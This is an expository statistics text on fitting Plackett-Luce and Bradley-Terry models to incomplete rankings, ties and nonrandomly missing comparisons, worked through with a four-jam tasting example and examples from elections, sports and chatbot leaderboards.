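Suppose one judge picks A as the best of the four jams, a second tastes only A and B and prefers A, and a third tastes all four and names A and B, in that order, as the best two. With worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the likelihood is 4/10 × 4/7 × 1/5, or about 0.046. With four equal worths, it is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 0.010. The likelihood is therefore about 4.4 times as high with the unequal worths.

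### Choices, subset rankings and top-n rankings

When a ranking is equivalent to a sequence of choices, each choice multiplies the likelihood by the chosen item's worth divided by the total worth of the items still available.

| Report | Jams offered | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupwise choice: A is best | A, B, C, D | 4/10 | 0.400 |
| Groupwise choice: A is best | A, B, D | 4/8 | 0.500 |
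| Subset ranking: A, B | A, B | 4/7 | 0.571 |
| Subset ranking: A, C, D | A, C, D | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
| Top-2 ranking: A, B | A, B, C, D | 4/10 × 3/6 | 0.200 |
| Complete ranking: A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.133 |

A sheet that reads "A, B" thus has a probability of 4/7 as a subset ranking and 1/5 as a top-2 ranking. In the subset ranking, the judge tasted only A and B and made one choice, so the denominator is their total worth, 7. In the top-2 ranking, the judge tasted all four jams and passed over C and D twice, so both denominators include the worths of C and D.

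The likelihood includes every item the judge could have chosen, even those left unranked, and omits items the judge was never offered. Luce's axiom justifies this omission because it implies that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whether or not C and D are available.

For a top-n ranking of items 1, 2, …, n, with W the total worth of everything on offer, the factor is

w(1)/W × w(2)/(W − w(1)) × … × w(n)/(W − w(1) − … − w(n−1)).

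Guiver and Snelson get the same result by writing out the product for a complete ranking and deleting every factor after the nth. This works because the probabilities of all possible orders of the unranked items add up to one. A top-3 ranking of four jams is already complete because only one jam is left for last place. Mollica and Tardella (2016) make this point for the general case in *PLMIX*.

The formula takes the length of the list as given. If judges choose how many jams to name, the length may also be informative, and *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (2024) adds a separate model for length.

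### Partial orders

Some incomplete rankings are partial orders, sets of comparisons that may leave some pairs undecided, rather than chains of choices. The Plackett-Luce probability of a partial order is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete orders that agree with it. For example, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train a language model by comparing several programs the model wrote for the same task. One program beats another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a test that the other fails, the pair is left undecided.

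Sometimes the sum simplifies to a single fraction. Suppose a judge reveals only that A ranks above both B and C, which is true in eight of the 24 complete orders. By internal consistency, we can ignore D and find the probability that A ranks first among the other three jams, which is 4/9.

Multiplying the probabilities of the two comparisons as if they were independent gives 4/7 × 4/6, or 0.381, which is too low because both comparisons involve A. A judge who puts A above B has probably given A a high score that day, which raises the chance that A also beats C from 67 to 78 per cent. When comparisons share no jam, their probabilities can be multiplied. For example, A ranks above C and B above D with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, because the four exponential clocks of the first section run independently.

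This matters whenever one person supplies several overlapping reports. In *Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings*, the manual of the R package PlackettLuce, Turner, Kosmidis and Firth use data from farmers in Nicaragua who each tried three of ten bean varieties. The farmers ranked the three and also said whether each was better or worse than the local variety. The manual's example enters the ranking and the three comparisons as four separate observations. Suppose the three varieties have the worths of A, B and C, the local one has that of D, and a farmer reports the order A, B, C with all three better than the local variety. The four factors multiply to 0.107, but the probability of the single order A, B, C, D is 0.133. Multiplying separate factors assumes that farmers judge afresh for each question rather than answering from one order they have in mind.

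The report "D is last of the four" does not collapse. The judge must choose A, B and C before D, in any of six orders, and each order has its own denominators. The six probabilities add up to 0.551, D's chance of fourth place in the first section. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, derive another route from the exponential clocks. D's clock rings before all the clocks in some group with probability 1/(1 + the group's total worth), so inclusion and exclusion gives the answer:

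1. Start from 1 and subtract the probabilities that D rings before A, before B and before C, which are 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3.
2. This subtracts some cases more than once, so add back the probabilities that D rings before both A and B, both A and C, and both B and C: 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6.
3. Subtract the probability that D rings before all three, 1/10.

The result is again 0.551. With three jams above D, this takes eight terms instead of six, but with ten items above the rest it takes 1,024 terms instead of about 3.6 million.

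Irregular partial orders need a more general method. Suppose A has good taste and texture, B good taste and colour, C only good taste and D only good colour. Comparing the jams as Yamashita and colleagues compare programs puts A above C, and B above both C and D, and leaves the other pairs open. Yamashita and colleagues work from the top and consider each item that could come next without breaking a comparison:

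- A comes first with probability 4/10. B must then beat C and D, which has probability 3/6.
- B comes first with probability 3/10. A must then beat C, with D free to fall anywhere, which has probability 4/6.

The total is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, while multiplying the probabilities of the three comparisons would give 0.3. Ranking C or D first would contradict a comparison, but their worths still belong in the first denominator because the judge could have chosen them.

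### When the sum is too large

The method just described stores one number for each set of items that can remain, so the work depends on the number of subsets instead of the number of orders. Eight programs have 40,320 orders but at most 256 subsets. In the coding experiments of Yamashita and colleagues, which used groups of eight programs, computing the likelihood this way instead of a standard training objective added less than 0.1 per cent to the training time. But the number of subsets can double with each new item, so forty items may have about a trillion.

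Data that fall into ordered groups allow a shortcut. Star ratings are an example, with every five-star film above every four-star film and no order within a group. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, note that summing over orders is hopeless even for a group of twenty, which has more than 10^18 of them. They replace the sum with an integral over one variable. For "D is last" it is

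∫ (1 − u^4)(1 − u^3)(1 − u^2) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

Here u is the probability that a clock with D's rate has not rung by a given time, and 1 − u^4 is the probability that A's clock has rung by then. The brackets for B and C work the same way. When D's clock rings, u is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so integrating over u averages over D's ringing time. Multiplying out the brackets would give the eight terms above, but a computer can instead evaluate the product at many values of u. Each evaluation needs only one bracket per item in the upper group. Ma and colleagues used this method to train models that rank about a million items.

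Zhu and colleagues prefer an approximation for recommender systems, where a user's clicked items should rank above the others in no particular order. Their formula is the probability of drawing each clicked item exactly once when drawing with replacement. For A and B above C and D, it gives 2 × 4/10 × 3/10 = 0.24, while the exact value is 0.371. The two values are close when the items without clicks hold nearly all the worth, as they might in a large catalogue. Ma and colleagues tested an older method that uses the same expression, and their integral recovered the true worths better on simulated data.

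When a partial order has no convenient structure, analysts can sample complete orders that agree with it. In *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) start from a guess at the worths and draw several such orders for each judge's report. They fit new worths to the drawn orders as if the judges had supplied them, then repeat both steps.

The difficulty is drawing the orders with the right probabilities. One natural procedure inserts the items one at a time, using only positions that the report allows. Liu and colleagues show that this can give the wrong probabilities, using an example with worths of 1, 2 and 3, like those of D, C and B. Suppose the judge put D above B. The procedure first places C above D with probability 2/3, and B must then go below D, so the order C, D, B comes up with probability 2/3. Its correct probability, given that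 D is above B, is only 1/3. The procedure gets this wrong because, when it places C, it ignores how unlikely B is to then come last.

Liu and colleagues correct this by accepting or rejecting each proposed order with a suitable probability. Their other sampler, which uses the noisy scores underlying the model, performed better on synthetic data. Sampling avoids a sum that is too large to compute but introduces random error, which the analyst can reduce by drawing more orders.

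### Two kinds of tie

A judge who declares A and B equal may mean either of two things, and they need different formulas.

The tie may hide a strict order that the judge lacked the time or palate to detect. The analyst then treats the ranking as a partial order and adds the probabilities of all the strict orders consistent with it, which requires no new parameter. If A and B tie ahead of C, with D last, the probability is P(A, B, C, D) + P(B, A, C, D) = 0.133 + 0.114 = 0.248.

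Or the tie may be a real outcome, like a draw in football, with no hidden winner. Roger Davidson extended Bradley-Terry to ties in 1970, and Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extended Davidson's model to larger groups. In the Davidson-Luce model, every possible set T of joint winners has the weight

δ(t) × (product of the worths in T)^(1/t),

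where t is the number of items in T. Dividing this by the sum of the weights of all possible sets of winners gives the probability. A single winner has δ(1) = 1, so its weight is just its worth. The parameters δ(2), δ(3) and so on describe how common ties of each size are. To get a ranking, the judge repeats the procedure with the remaining items, and ties can occur at any stage.

If δ(2) is 0.5, a comparison of A and B has weights of 4 for A, 3 for B and 0.5 × √12 = 1.73 for a tie. The probabilities are 45.8, 34.4 and 19.8 per cent. Two jams of equal worth would tie with probability δ(2)/(2 + δ(2)), or 20 per cent, which is the highest tie probability possible for a pair.

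The odds of A over B, given that one of them wins outright, are still 4 to 3, so Firth and colleagues describe the model as compatible with Luce's axiom. If every pair meets equally often, the estimated worths also put the competitors in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a draw.

The model with ties is compatible with the axiom, but it isn't internally consistent. Suppose three jams have equal worth, δ(2) = 0.5, and three-way ties can't occur. When a judge compares only two of the jams, they tie 20 per cent of the time. In a ranking of all three, the same two tie at the top with probability 0.5/4.5, or below the third with probability 1/4.5 × 0.2, for a total of 15.6 per cent. So when ties are real outcomes, an analyst can't generally remove items from a ranking and treat the rest as if the judge had compared only those.

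The formula can also misrepresent ties that come from coarse ratings. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, consider independent ratings on a two-point scale. Suppose each jam's worth is its odds of getting a thumbs up, so that A gets one with probability 4/5 and B with probability 3/4. If only one of them gets a thumbs up, the odds are 4 to 3 that it is A, just as in Bradley-Terry. But A and B tie 65 per cent of the time, and C and D tie 50 per cent. To match these figures, δ(2) would have to be about 3.8 for A and B and 2.1 for C and D, so no single tie parameter fits both pairs.

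Large ties take a lot of computation because the denominator includes every possible set of joint winners. Four jams have 15 such sets, and each additional item roughly doubles the number. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) warns that ties among more than four items may be impractical to compute. Turner and colleagues give the same limit as a rule of thumb for data with more than ten items and 1,000 rankings.

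### Coding errors

Analysts can easily enter a top-n ranking as a subset ranking, or the reverse. This mistake can cause large errors in the estimates, and more data will not remove them.

Suppose a very large number of judges taste all four jams and report their best two in order, and an analyst enters their sheets as subset rankings of two jams. A beats D 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time on sheets that name both, because D appears on a sheet only when it has done unusually well. The fit leaves out its many poor results. The ratio of "A, D" sheets to "D, A" sheets is (10 − 1)/(10 − 4), and the same pattern holds for every pair, so the estimated worths are in the proportions 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9.

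Now suppose each judge tastes and ranks just two jams, drawn at random, and the analyst enters the results as top-2 rankings of all four. Each tasted jam is then counted as beating the two jams that the judge never tasted. All four jams are tasted equally often, so their estimates are almost equal.

| Jam | True share of total worth | Top-2 rankings entered as subset rankings | Subset rankings entered as top-2 rankings |
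|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30.5% | 26.6% |
| B | 30% | 26.2% | 25.7% |
| C | 20% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| D | 10% | 20.4% | 23.0% |

Both errors leave the order of the jams unchanged in this example, but only because the organisers treated all four alike. If they had served one jam more often than the others, entering the sheets as top-2 rankings would have raised its estimated worth whether or not people liked it.

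Another common shortcut is to code unranked items as tied for last place. Whether this does harm depends on how the software treats ties. Suppose a judge tasted all four jams and named A and B as the best two. If the software sums over hidden orders, entering C and D as tied for third place gives the correct probability of 0.2, because the probabilities of the two possible orders of C and D add up to one. If it uses the Davidson-Luce formula, the same entry means that the judge found C and D equal. Thousands of such entries would inflate the tie parameter. They would also pull together the worths of the jams that judges tend to leave out, because ties are most probable between jams of equal worth.

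The shortcut is wrong under either meaning for jams that the judge never tasted. A judge who tasted A and C and preferred A contributes a factor of 2/3. Entering B and D as tied for last adds four defeats that never happened and, even with the sum over hidden orders, changes the factor to 4/10 × 2/6, or 0.133. The same error can occur in recommender systems. The lower group used by Zhu and colleagues contains both items that users rejected and items that they never interacted with, which some users may never have seen.

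### What the software accepts

The term "partial ranking" is ambiguous in software too. A table by Mollica and Tardella lists both PlackettLuce and their own R package, PLMIX, as accepting partial rankings. But PLMIX takes top-n rankings without ties, while PlackettLuce takes subset rankings and allows ties.

The manual for PlackettLuce 0.4.5, built in May 2026, describes top-n rankings as "not currently supported". In the package's data format, a rank of zero or a missing value means that the judge did not rank the item, and the likelihood leaves that item out. The package also discards any ranking with only one item, so an analyst who enters "A is the best of four" as a 1 and three zeros loses the whole observation.

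PrefLib, a public library of preference data, has separate file types for complete and incomplete orders, but Turner and colleagues warn that these do not distinguish subset rankings from top-n rankings. The analyst therefore has to find out from the original study which items the judges saw.

Programs also differ in how they handle ties. PlackettLuce treats them as real outcomes and uses the Davidson-Luce formula. The R package ROlogit sums over the strict orders that could underlie a tie. Turner and colleagues suggest ROlogit as an alternative when many items tie.

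An analyst whose software takes only one kind of ranking can often rewrite the data as groupwise choices. For example, the top-2 ranking "A, B" becomes a choice of A from all four jams and a choice of B from the remaining three. Any program that fits groupwise choices from varying sets will then give the ranking the correct likelihood factor of 1/5.

One can check which convention a program follows by setting all worths equal and computing the log-likelihood contribution of a sheet that lists "A, B". The contribution should be −0.69 if the program treats the sheet as a subset ranking, which has probability 1/2, and −2.48 if it treats the sheet as a top-2 ranking of four jams, which has probability 1/12.

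## When can missing items safely be ignored?

An analyst who enters the factor 4/5 for "A over D", leaving out B and C, makes two assumptions. The first is Luce's axiom, under which the odds of A over D are 4 to 1 whichever other items are available. The second is that the outcome of the comparison did not affect whether it was included in the data. Authors often conflate the two, but the second can fail even when every judge obeys the axiom.

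### Keeping only the first two places

Suppose each judge ranks all four jams, following the usual worths, and a clerk copies the first two places onto a card as a bare comparison, such as "A beat D". The previous section used the odds on such cards to show the cost of a coding error. The general ratio follows from the top-2 likelihood. With W as the total worth on the table, the probabilities of "i beat j" and "j beat i" both contain w(i) × w(j)/W, which cancels when one is divided by the other and leaves

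odds of i over j on the cards = (W − w(j)) / (W − w(i)).

This gives 1.5 instead of 4 for A over D, and 7/6 instead of 4/3 for A over B.

The odds on the cards depend on W, and therefore on jams that a card does not mention. Adding a fifth jam with a worth of 90 lowers the odds of A over D on the cards from 1.5 to 99/96, which is nearly even. An analyst comparing the two fairs might conclude that the judges had violated Luce's axiom, when the clerk had caused the difference.

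Checking the paired comparisons would not reveal the problem either, because the false odds still multiply correctly (7/6 × 8/7 = 8/6). Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, give an example with worths of 14, 5 and 1, where keeping only the top two items of each ranking reduces the odds of the best item over the worst from 14 to about 3.2. They remark that the recorded frequencies are no longer coherent with a Plackett-Luce model. This is true of the model with the original worths, but a Bradley-Terry model with worths of 1/6, 1/15 and 1/19 fits the frequencies perfectly.

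The top-n likelihood corrects the error if the analyst knows which jams were offered. The card "A beat D" then contributes 4/10 × 1/6 instead of 4/5. From the cards, the analyst can work out that the values of W − w(i) are in the proportions 6, 7, 8 and 9. For four jams these values must add up to 3W, so W is 10 on that scale and the worths are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without the full list of jams, the analyst cannot take this last step.

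### Keeping other places

The bias depends on which two places the clerk keeps.

| Places on the card | Odds of A over D | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Second and third | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| First and third | 2.86 | 1.44 |
| Third and fourth | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Second and fourth | 7.57 | 1.64 |
| First and fourth | 11.31 | 1.91 |
| Two places drawn at random | 4.00 | 1.33 |

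Keeping only the first and last places from each ranking exaggerates the differences between jams. Keeping two places chosen at random causes no bias, because it is equivalent to choosing two jams at random.

Keeping only the last two places is also harmless. After the first two clocks ring, the remaining two behave as if they had just started, so the odds between them are the ratio of their worths. The worths do affect which pair is left. C and D fill the last two places in 37 per cent of rankings, and A and B in less than 5 per cent. The cards therefore include few comparisons of A with B, but those comparisons still follow the correct odds.

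A general condition covers most cases. The probability of a report is a sum over complete rankings, in which each term is the probability of the ranking times the probability that it leads to this report. If the second factor is the same for every ranking compatible with the report, it factors out of the sum. If it also doesn't involve the worths, it doesn't affect the estimates, and the analyst can ignore how the items went missing. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random and the missingness ignorable. Subsets drawn by lot before the tasting satisfy the condition, and so do top-n rankings with a fixed n.

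The cards with the first two places do not meet the condition when they are read as bare comparisons. "A beat D" is compatible with the ranking A, B, C, D, but the clerk would never have produced that card from it, because the first two places are A and B. The cards with the last two places fail the condition too, and their comparisons can be used only because the clocks are memoryless. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give a distribution without that property. In terms of jams, eight judges in ten rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, B, A. A beats B 80 per cent of the time, but on cards with the last two places A loses every comparison it appears in.

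### Recovering the order without the worths

In the same study, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues examine what an analyst can learn without knowing how the rankings became incomplete. This requires some restriction on how items go missing, because no method can discover that A is good if A is kept only when it comes last. They therefore assume *rank-dependent coarsening*, in which positions in the full ranking are selected at random and the items in those positions are kept. Some positions may be more likely to be selected than others, but the selection can't depend on which items occupy them.

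They prove that, if the complete rankings follow Plackett-Luce and the clerk keeps two places, the item with the higher worth still wins most of the recorded comparisons between any two items. If A has a higher worth than D, swapping them in any ranking that places A above D gives a less probable ranking. The clerk keeps the same places in both rankings, so "A beat D" must be recorded more often than "D beat A". This is why every entry in the table above exceeds 1.

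It follows that two methods recover the true order, given enough data. Copeland's method ranks items by how many opponents they beat in a majority of recorded meetings. Feedback arc set looks for the order that contradicts the fewest recorded comparisons. The paper has no such proof for Bradley-Terry, although its experiments suggest that it usually recovers the order too. For cards with the first two places, the formula above shows that it does, because the fitted worths are proportional to 1/(W − w(i)), which increases with the true worth.

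The proofs are a poor guide to performance when data are limited. In simulations with three to seven items, Bradley-Terry did slightly better than the other methods on Plackett-Luce rankings, while feedback arc set did visibly worse. Pairs taken from neighbouring places in a ranking were the hardest to learn from. When the rankings came from the Mallows model, Bradley-Terry did less well and Copeland's method did much better than the rest.

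The researchers also used complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, keeping one pair from each ranking. The methods performed about equally, and all did better with random pairs than with pairs from fixed places. Since nobody knows the true order of the sushi, the researchers compared each method's result with the order it produced from all the pairs. The experiment therefore measures lost information rather than accuracy.

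### Contestants who choose their events

In real data, selection often depends on the items themselves and not just on their places in the ranking. *The Paradox of Talent* (2023) reports that the top ten players in men's professional tennis tend to enter fewer tournaments than those ranked 10 to 50. Fang and colleagues note that the usual statistical analysis implicitly assumes that the choice of which items to compare is independent of their worths. The tennis pattern seems to violate this assumption.

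If worths are treated as fixed unknown numbers, that assumption is stricter than necessary. The likelihood uses only the probability that one player beats another given that they meet. Strong players can therefore meet more often, and organisers can pair players by their earlier results, as long as those results are in the data. Missing comparisons can't safely be ignored if the selection depends on chance variation in how players perform on the day.

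Whether missing comparisons can safely be ignored can depend on the estimation method. In college sports, stronger teams can often arrange more games at home than away. Karl (2018), in *Avoiding Bias Due to Nonrandom Scheduling When Modeling Trends in Home-Field Advantage*, simulated 18 seasons of six American sports on their real schedules, with a true home advantage of 3 points. When each team's strength was a free parameter, the average estimate was 3.00 in every sport. When the model treated strengths as random draws unrelated to the schedule, the average rose to 3.37 in college football and to 3.26 and 3.13 in men's and women's college basketball. For men's basketball, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 62 per cent of the time. Shuffling the teams before assigning them to the schedule removed the bias. These models predict score margins, not wins, but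 the same problem could affect any worth model that pulls its estimates towards a common average.

Selection on form is harder to repair. Suppose half of D's batches have a worth of 2 and half have a worth of 0.5. Over all batches, D would beat A 22 per cent of the time. If the producer sends only good batches to the fair, D wins 33 per cent, and its estimated worth is right for the jars judged there but too high for those in the shop. Players of online games may be able to do something similar by choosing opponents. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022) describes a player who seeks opponents of one rating when they feel overrated and another when they feel underrated, and so keeps a higher average rating than honest play would give.

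Chatbot makers have also been selective about which models they enter. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the leaderboard let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if every vote is fair, publishing only the highest score favors versions that scored well by chance. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

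Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Versions that really differ would also give the company a genuine gain from picking the best, so not all of the advantage is bias. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

### Voters who stop early

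Elections produce millions of incomplete rankings. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (McCune and Naber, 2026) examines 5.48 million ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. Voters could rank every candidate, but only 13.2 per cent ranked all of them or all but one.

Election rules sometimes limit how many candidates voters can rank. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) gives the example of Minneapolis, where voters can rank only three. Such a limit is ignorable if voters list their first three choices, because everyone stops at the same place however they would rank the remaining candidates.

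When voters choose how many candidates to rank, whether the missing ranks can be ignored depends on why they stopped. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, 21 per cent of voters whose first choice was Nick Begich named only one candidate, compared with 36 per cent for Sarah Palin and 31 per cent for Mary Peltola. These differences are harmless in themselves. A ballot that names only Begich is consistent with either order of the other two, and if stopping depends only on the first choice, stopping is equally likely under both orders. The missing ranks could not safely be ignored if, say, Begich voters who preferred Palin to Peltola were less willing to record that preference than those who preferred Peltola to Palin.

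In the Alaskan count, the result could have depended on the missing second choices. After Begich's elimination, Peltola beat Palin by 91,265 votes to 86,044, while 11,262 ballots named only Begich. Of the Begich voters who named a second choice, 64 per cent chose Palin. If the others had split the same way, Peltola would still have won, by about 2,150 votes. Palin would have needed more than 73 per cent of them to win.

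McCune and Naber ran similar exercises on the Scottish ballots. When they added the strongest loser to the first blank space on every ballot that omitted that candidate, the result changed in 69.6 per cent of elections and for 20 per cent of seats. When they filled in the blanks using longer ballots that began the same way, only 3.5 per cent of seats changed. The second figure is more realistic, but it assumes that stopping is ignorable given the choices already listed. This assumption can't be checked from the ballots because, as McCune and Naber point out, they don't show whether voters stopped because ranking was tiring, because they were indifferent, or for strategic reasons.

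### Judges who do not know every item

A judge naming a favourite jam from memory can only choose among those that come to mind. Suppose everyone knows D but only one judge in five knows A, and judges who know both name A with probability 4/5. A then gets 0.2 × 4/5, or 16 per cent, of the votes, so D appears to have more than five times A's worth. Unlike rank-dependent coarsening, selection by recall can reverse the estimated order of the items.

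Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2024), in *When the Universe is Too Big*, add a consideration step to the Plackett-Luce model. Each item comes to mind independently with its own probability, and the judge ranks the best few of the items that came to mind. They prove that the rankings cannot determine these probabilities, even with unlimited data and known worths, but can bound them. If A has the higher worth but D appears in the top places more often, judges must think of D more often. The sheets that name both A and D show which has the higher worth, because the judge must have considered both, but the odds on those sheets are still distorted, as they were on the clerk's cards.

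The data come from an experiment in which people named the three US states they thought had contributed most to the country's history, and separately rated ten states chosen at random. The ratings gave estimates of the worths that didn't depend on which states people could recall. Under the model, people considered Massachusetts and Virginia at least 59 per cent of the time when naming states, and Missouri at most 11 per cent.

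Another approach gives more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be observed. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, apply it to 311,089 transactions at a Taiwanese online wine retailer. They estimate the probability that a customer noticed each kind of wine, then divide each comparison's weight by the product of the probabilities for the two wines compared. If the probability of noticing a wine depended only on the wine, a correct worth model would not need this correction, though weighting could still help when the model is only approximate.

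The larger difficulty is that an unpopular wine and an unseen wine look much alike in the data. The researchers record a preference whenever a customer bought one kind of wine and not another, and they use the same purchases to estimate what customers noticed. The method recommended wines better than a popularity-based benchmark, but that comparison tests the whole model, not just the weighting.

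Analysts can also model the gaps directly. In *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012) combine a Bradley-Terry model for the answers with a second model for which answers are missing. In a survey comparing five qualities of teachers, they found little evidence that the gaps depended on what the missing answers would have been. This is weak reassurance, since *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) warns that distinguishing gaps that depend on the missing answers from gaps that don't may take a very large number of observations. Asking people which items they considered is often easier, and some of the single-choice studies cited by Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues did this.

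## How are worths estimated, and when do the data determine them?

After coding the reports and deciding which gaps to ignore, an analyst usually estimates the worths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the worths that give those reports the highest probability. A simple procedure finds these estimates when the data are sufficient. Otherwise, some of the estimates are infinite, although a computer program may still print a finite number.

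### The log-likelihood

Groupwise choices, subset rankings and top-n rankings all break down into single choices, so the logarithm of the likelihood is a sum with one term per choice:

u(chosen item) − ln(sum of e^(u(k)) over every available item k).

A full order of m items contributes m − 1 terms. Rankings of different subsets can be added to the same sum because each term involves only the items available at that choice.

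Suppose two judges have reported. The first tasted A, B and C and ranked them in that order. The second tasted only A and C and preferred C. With a, b and c as the unknown worths, the likelihood is

a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c) × c/(a + c).

The log-likelihood is concave in the log-worths, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. To see why, let each log-worth u(k) change at its own constant rate d(k). The first part of each term then changes linearly, so its second derivative is zero. Differentiating the second part twice gives minus the variance of d(k), with k drawn from the choice set according to the model's choice probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so every term is concave, and so is their sum. Hunter proves the same result with Hölder's inequality.

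The curvature is zero only if the log-worths of all the items in each choice set change at the same rate. If overlapping choice sets link all the items, every log-worth must then change at the same rate, which only rescales the worths. This argument does not apply to the worths themselves, because −ln(a + b) curves upwards as b increases.

### Hunter's algorithm

At the maximum of the likelihood, the number of times judges picked item i equals the number the model expects. The expected number is the sum of w(i)/T over the choices that offered item i, where T is the total worth of the items offered in each choice. This equation can't be solved directly because every T contains unknown worths.

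Hunter's minorization-maximization (MM) algorithm starts from a guess and improves it. The logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so if T₀ is the total under the current guess,

−ln T ≥ 1 − ln T₀ − T/T₀.

Replacing each −ln T with the right-hand side gives a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current guess. Any step that raises the simpler function therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. The simpler function also splits into a separate piece for each item, and its maximum is at

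new w(i) = (times judges picked i) / (sum of 1/T₀ over the choices that offered i).

In the two-judge example, start with all worths equal to 1. Jam A was on offer in two choices, where the worths totalled 3 and 2, and won one, so its new worth is 1/(1/3 + 1/2) = 1.2. Jam C was on offer in all three choices, where the worths totalled 3, 2 and 2, and won one, so its new worth is 1/(1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.75.

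| Step | A | B | C | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |
| First update | 1.200 | 1.200 | 0.750 | 0.0902 |
| Second update | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.745 | 0.0902 |

The exact solution gives A and B each 1.618 times the worth of C. A and B have equal estimates, even though the only judge to taste both preferred A, because the likelihood depends only on the choice sets and on how often each item won. Each was on offer once among all three jams and once against C alone, and each won one of those two choices.

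Zermelo used the version for pairs in 1929. It can be slow, and Fang and colleagues describe Newman's 2023 rearrangement of the same equations, which usually converges much faster. On networks where nearly all comparisons run between two groups, Newman's version can diverge if the program updates all the worths at once instead of one after another.

### Infinite estimates

Suppose only the first judge had reported. The likelihood, a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c), approaches 1 as A's worth grows relative to B's and B's relative to C's, so it has no maximum. The algorithm sets C's worth to zero at the first update. A's worth is then 2.5 times B's, and the ratio grows by 2 at every later update. A program that stops when the likelihood barely changes will eventually print a ratio, but that ratio will depend only on when the program stopped.

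Lester Ford gave the general condition for the data to determine the worths in 1957. For every split of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat one in the other. In a ranking, an item beats every item below it. Under this condition, now called strong connectivity, the estimates are finite and unique up to scale, and Hunter's algorithm converges to them from any starting point. If one group won every comparison with the other, doubling all its worths would always raise the likelihood, so no finite estimates would maximize it.

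The condition can fail even when no item is undefeated. In each row below, A and B have beaten each other, and so have C and D.

| Results between the two pairs | Linked by comparisons? | Strongly connected? | Worths of A and B relative to C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Any value fits equally well |
| B beat C | Yes | No | Infinite |
| B beat C, and D beat A | Yes | Yes | Finite |

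In the second row, every jam has both won and lost, but the estimates still diverge. Plain connectedness, which holds in the second and third rows, makes the worths identifiable, meaning that two different sets of worths on the same scale cannot give the same probabilities for all possible results. Plain connectedness depends only on which comparisons took place, but strong connectivity also depends on which jams won, so a well-designed study can fail that condition by chance. If A's true worth is four times D's and ten judges compare only these two jams, A wins all ten comparisons about 11 per cent of the time, and its estimated worth is then infinite.

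Larger data sets can also fail to determine the worths. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) reports a simulation in which the estimates diverged with 1,024 items and 8,192 paired comparisons, or 16 per item. Data that record only the winner are more at risk, because the estimates are then finite only if every item wins at least once.

### Priors, penalties and imaginary opponents

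One remedy is to split the items into strongly connected groups and estimate the worths separately within each. This adds no assumptions, but it gives no numerical comparison between groups.

The other remedies add information. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared log-worths from the log-likelihood, which pulls the estimates away from extreme values. The resulting estimates are the most probable log-worths given the data and a normal prior, a distribution that describes the analyst's belief about the log-worths before seeing the data. A gamma prior on the worths adds one constant to the numerator of Hunter's update and another to the denominator. With suitable constants, every estimate is positive and finite.

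Analysts can also make the data strongly connected by giving each real item equal numbers of wins and losses against a hypothetical item. The R package PlackettLuce does this by default, with half a win and half a loss per item.

When there are few data, the estimates can depend heavily on how many wins and losses are added. If the only real report is the ranking A, B, C, adding one win and one loss per jam gives worths of about 2.28, 1.03 and 0.42, relative to 1 for the hypothetical jam, so A's worth is about 5.4 times C's. Adding half a win and half a loss gives about 3.44, 1.02 and 0.28, which raises that ratio to about 12.

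These methods also produce estimates when no comparisons link two groups. If jams A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, and so do C and D, the imaginary results give all four the same estimated worth, even though nobody has compared A or B with C or D. An analyst should therefore check that the comparisons connect all the items before adding a penalty, because afterwards the gap can't be seen in the estimates.

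### The 2002 NASCAR season

Hunter tested the algorithm on the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. The season had 36 races of 43 cars each and 87 drivers, some of whom entered only once. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so strong connectivity failed. Hunter removed them, which has the same effect on the other estimates as giving them a worth of zero.

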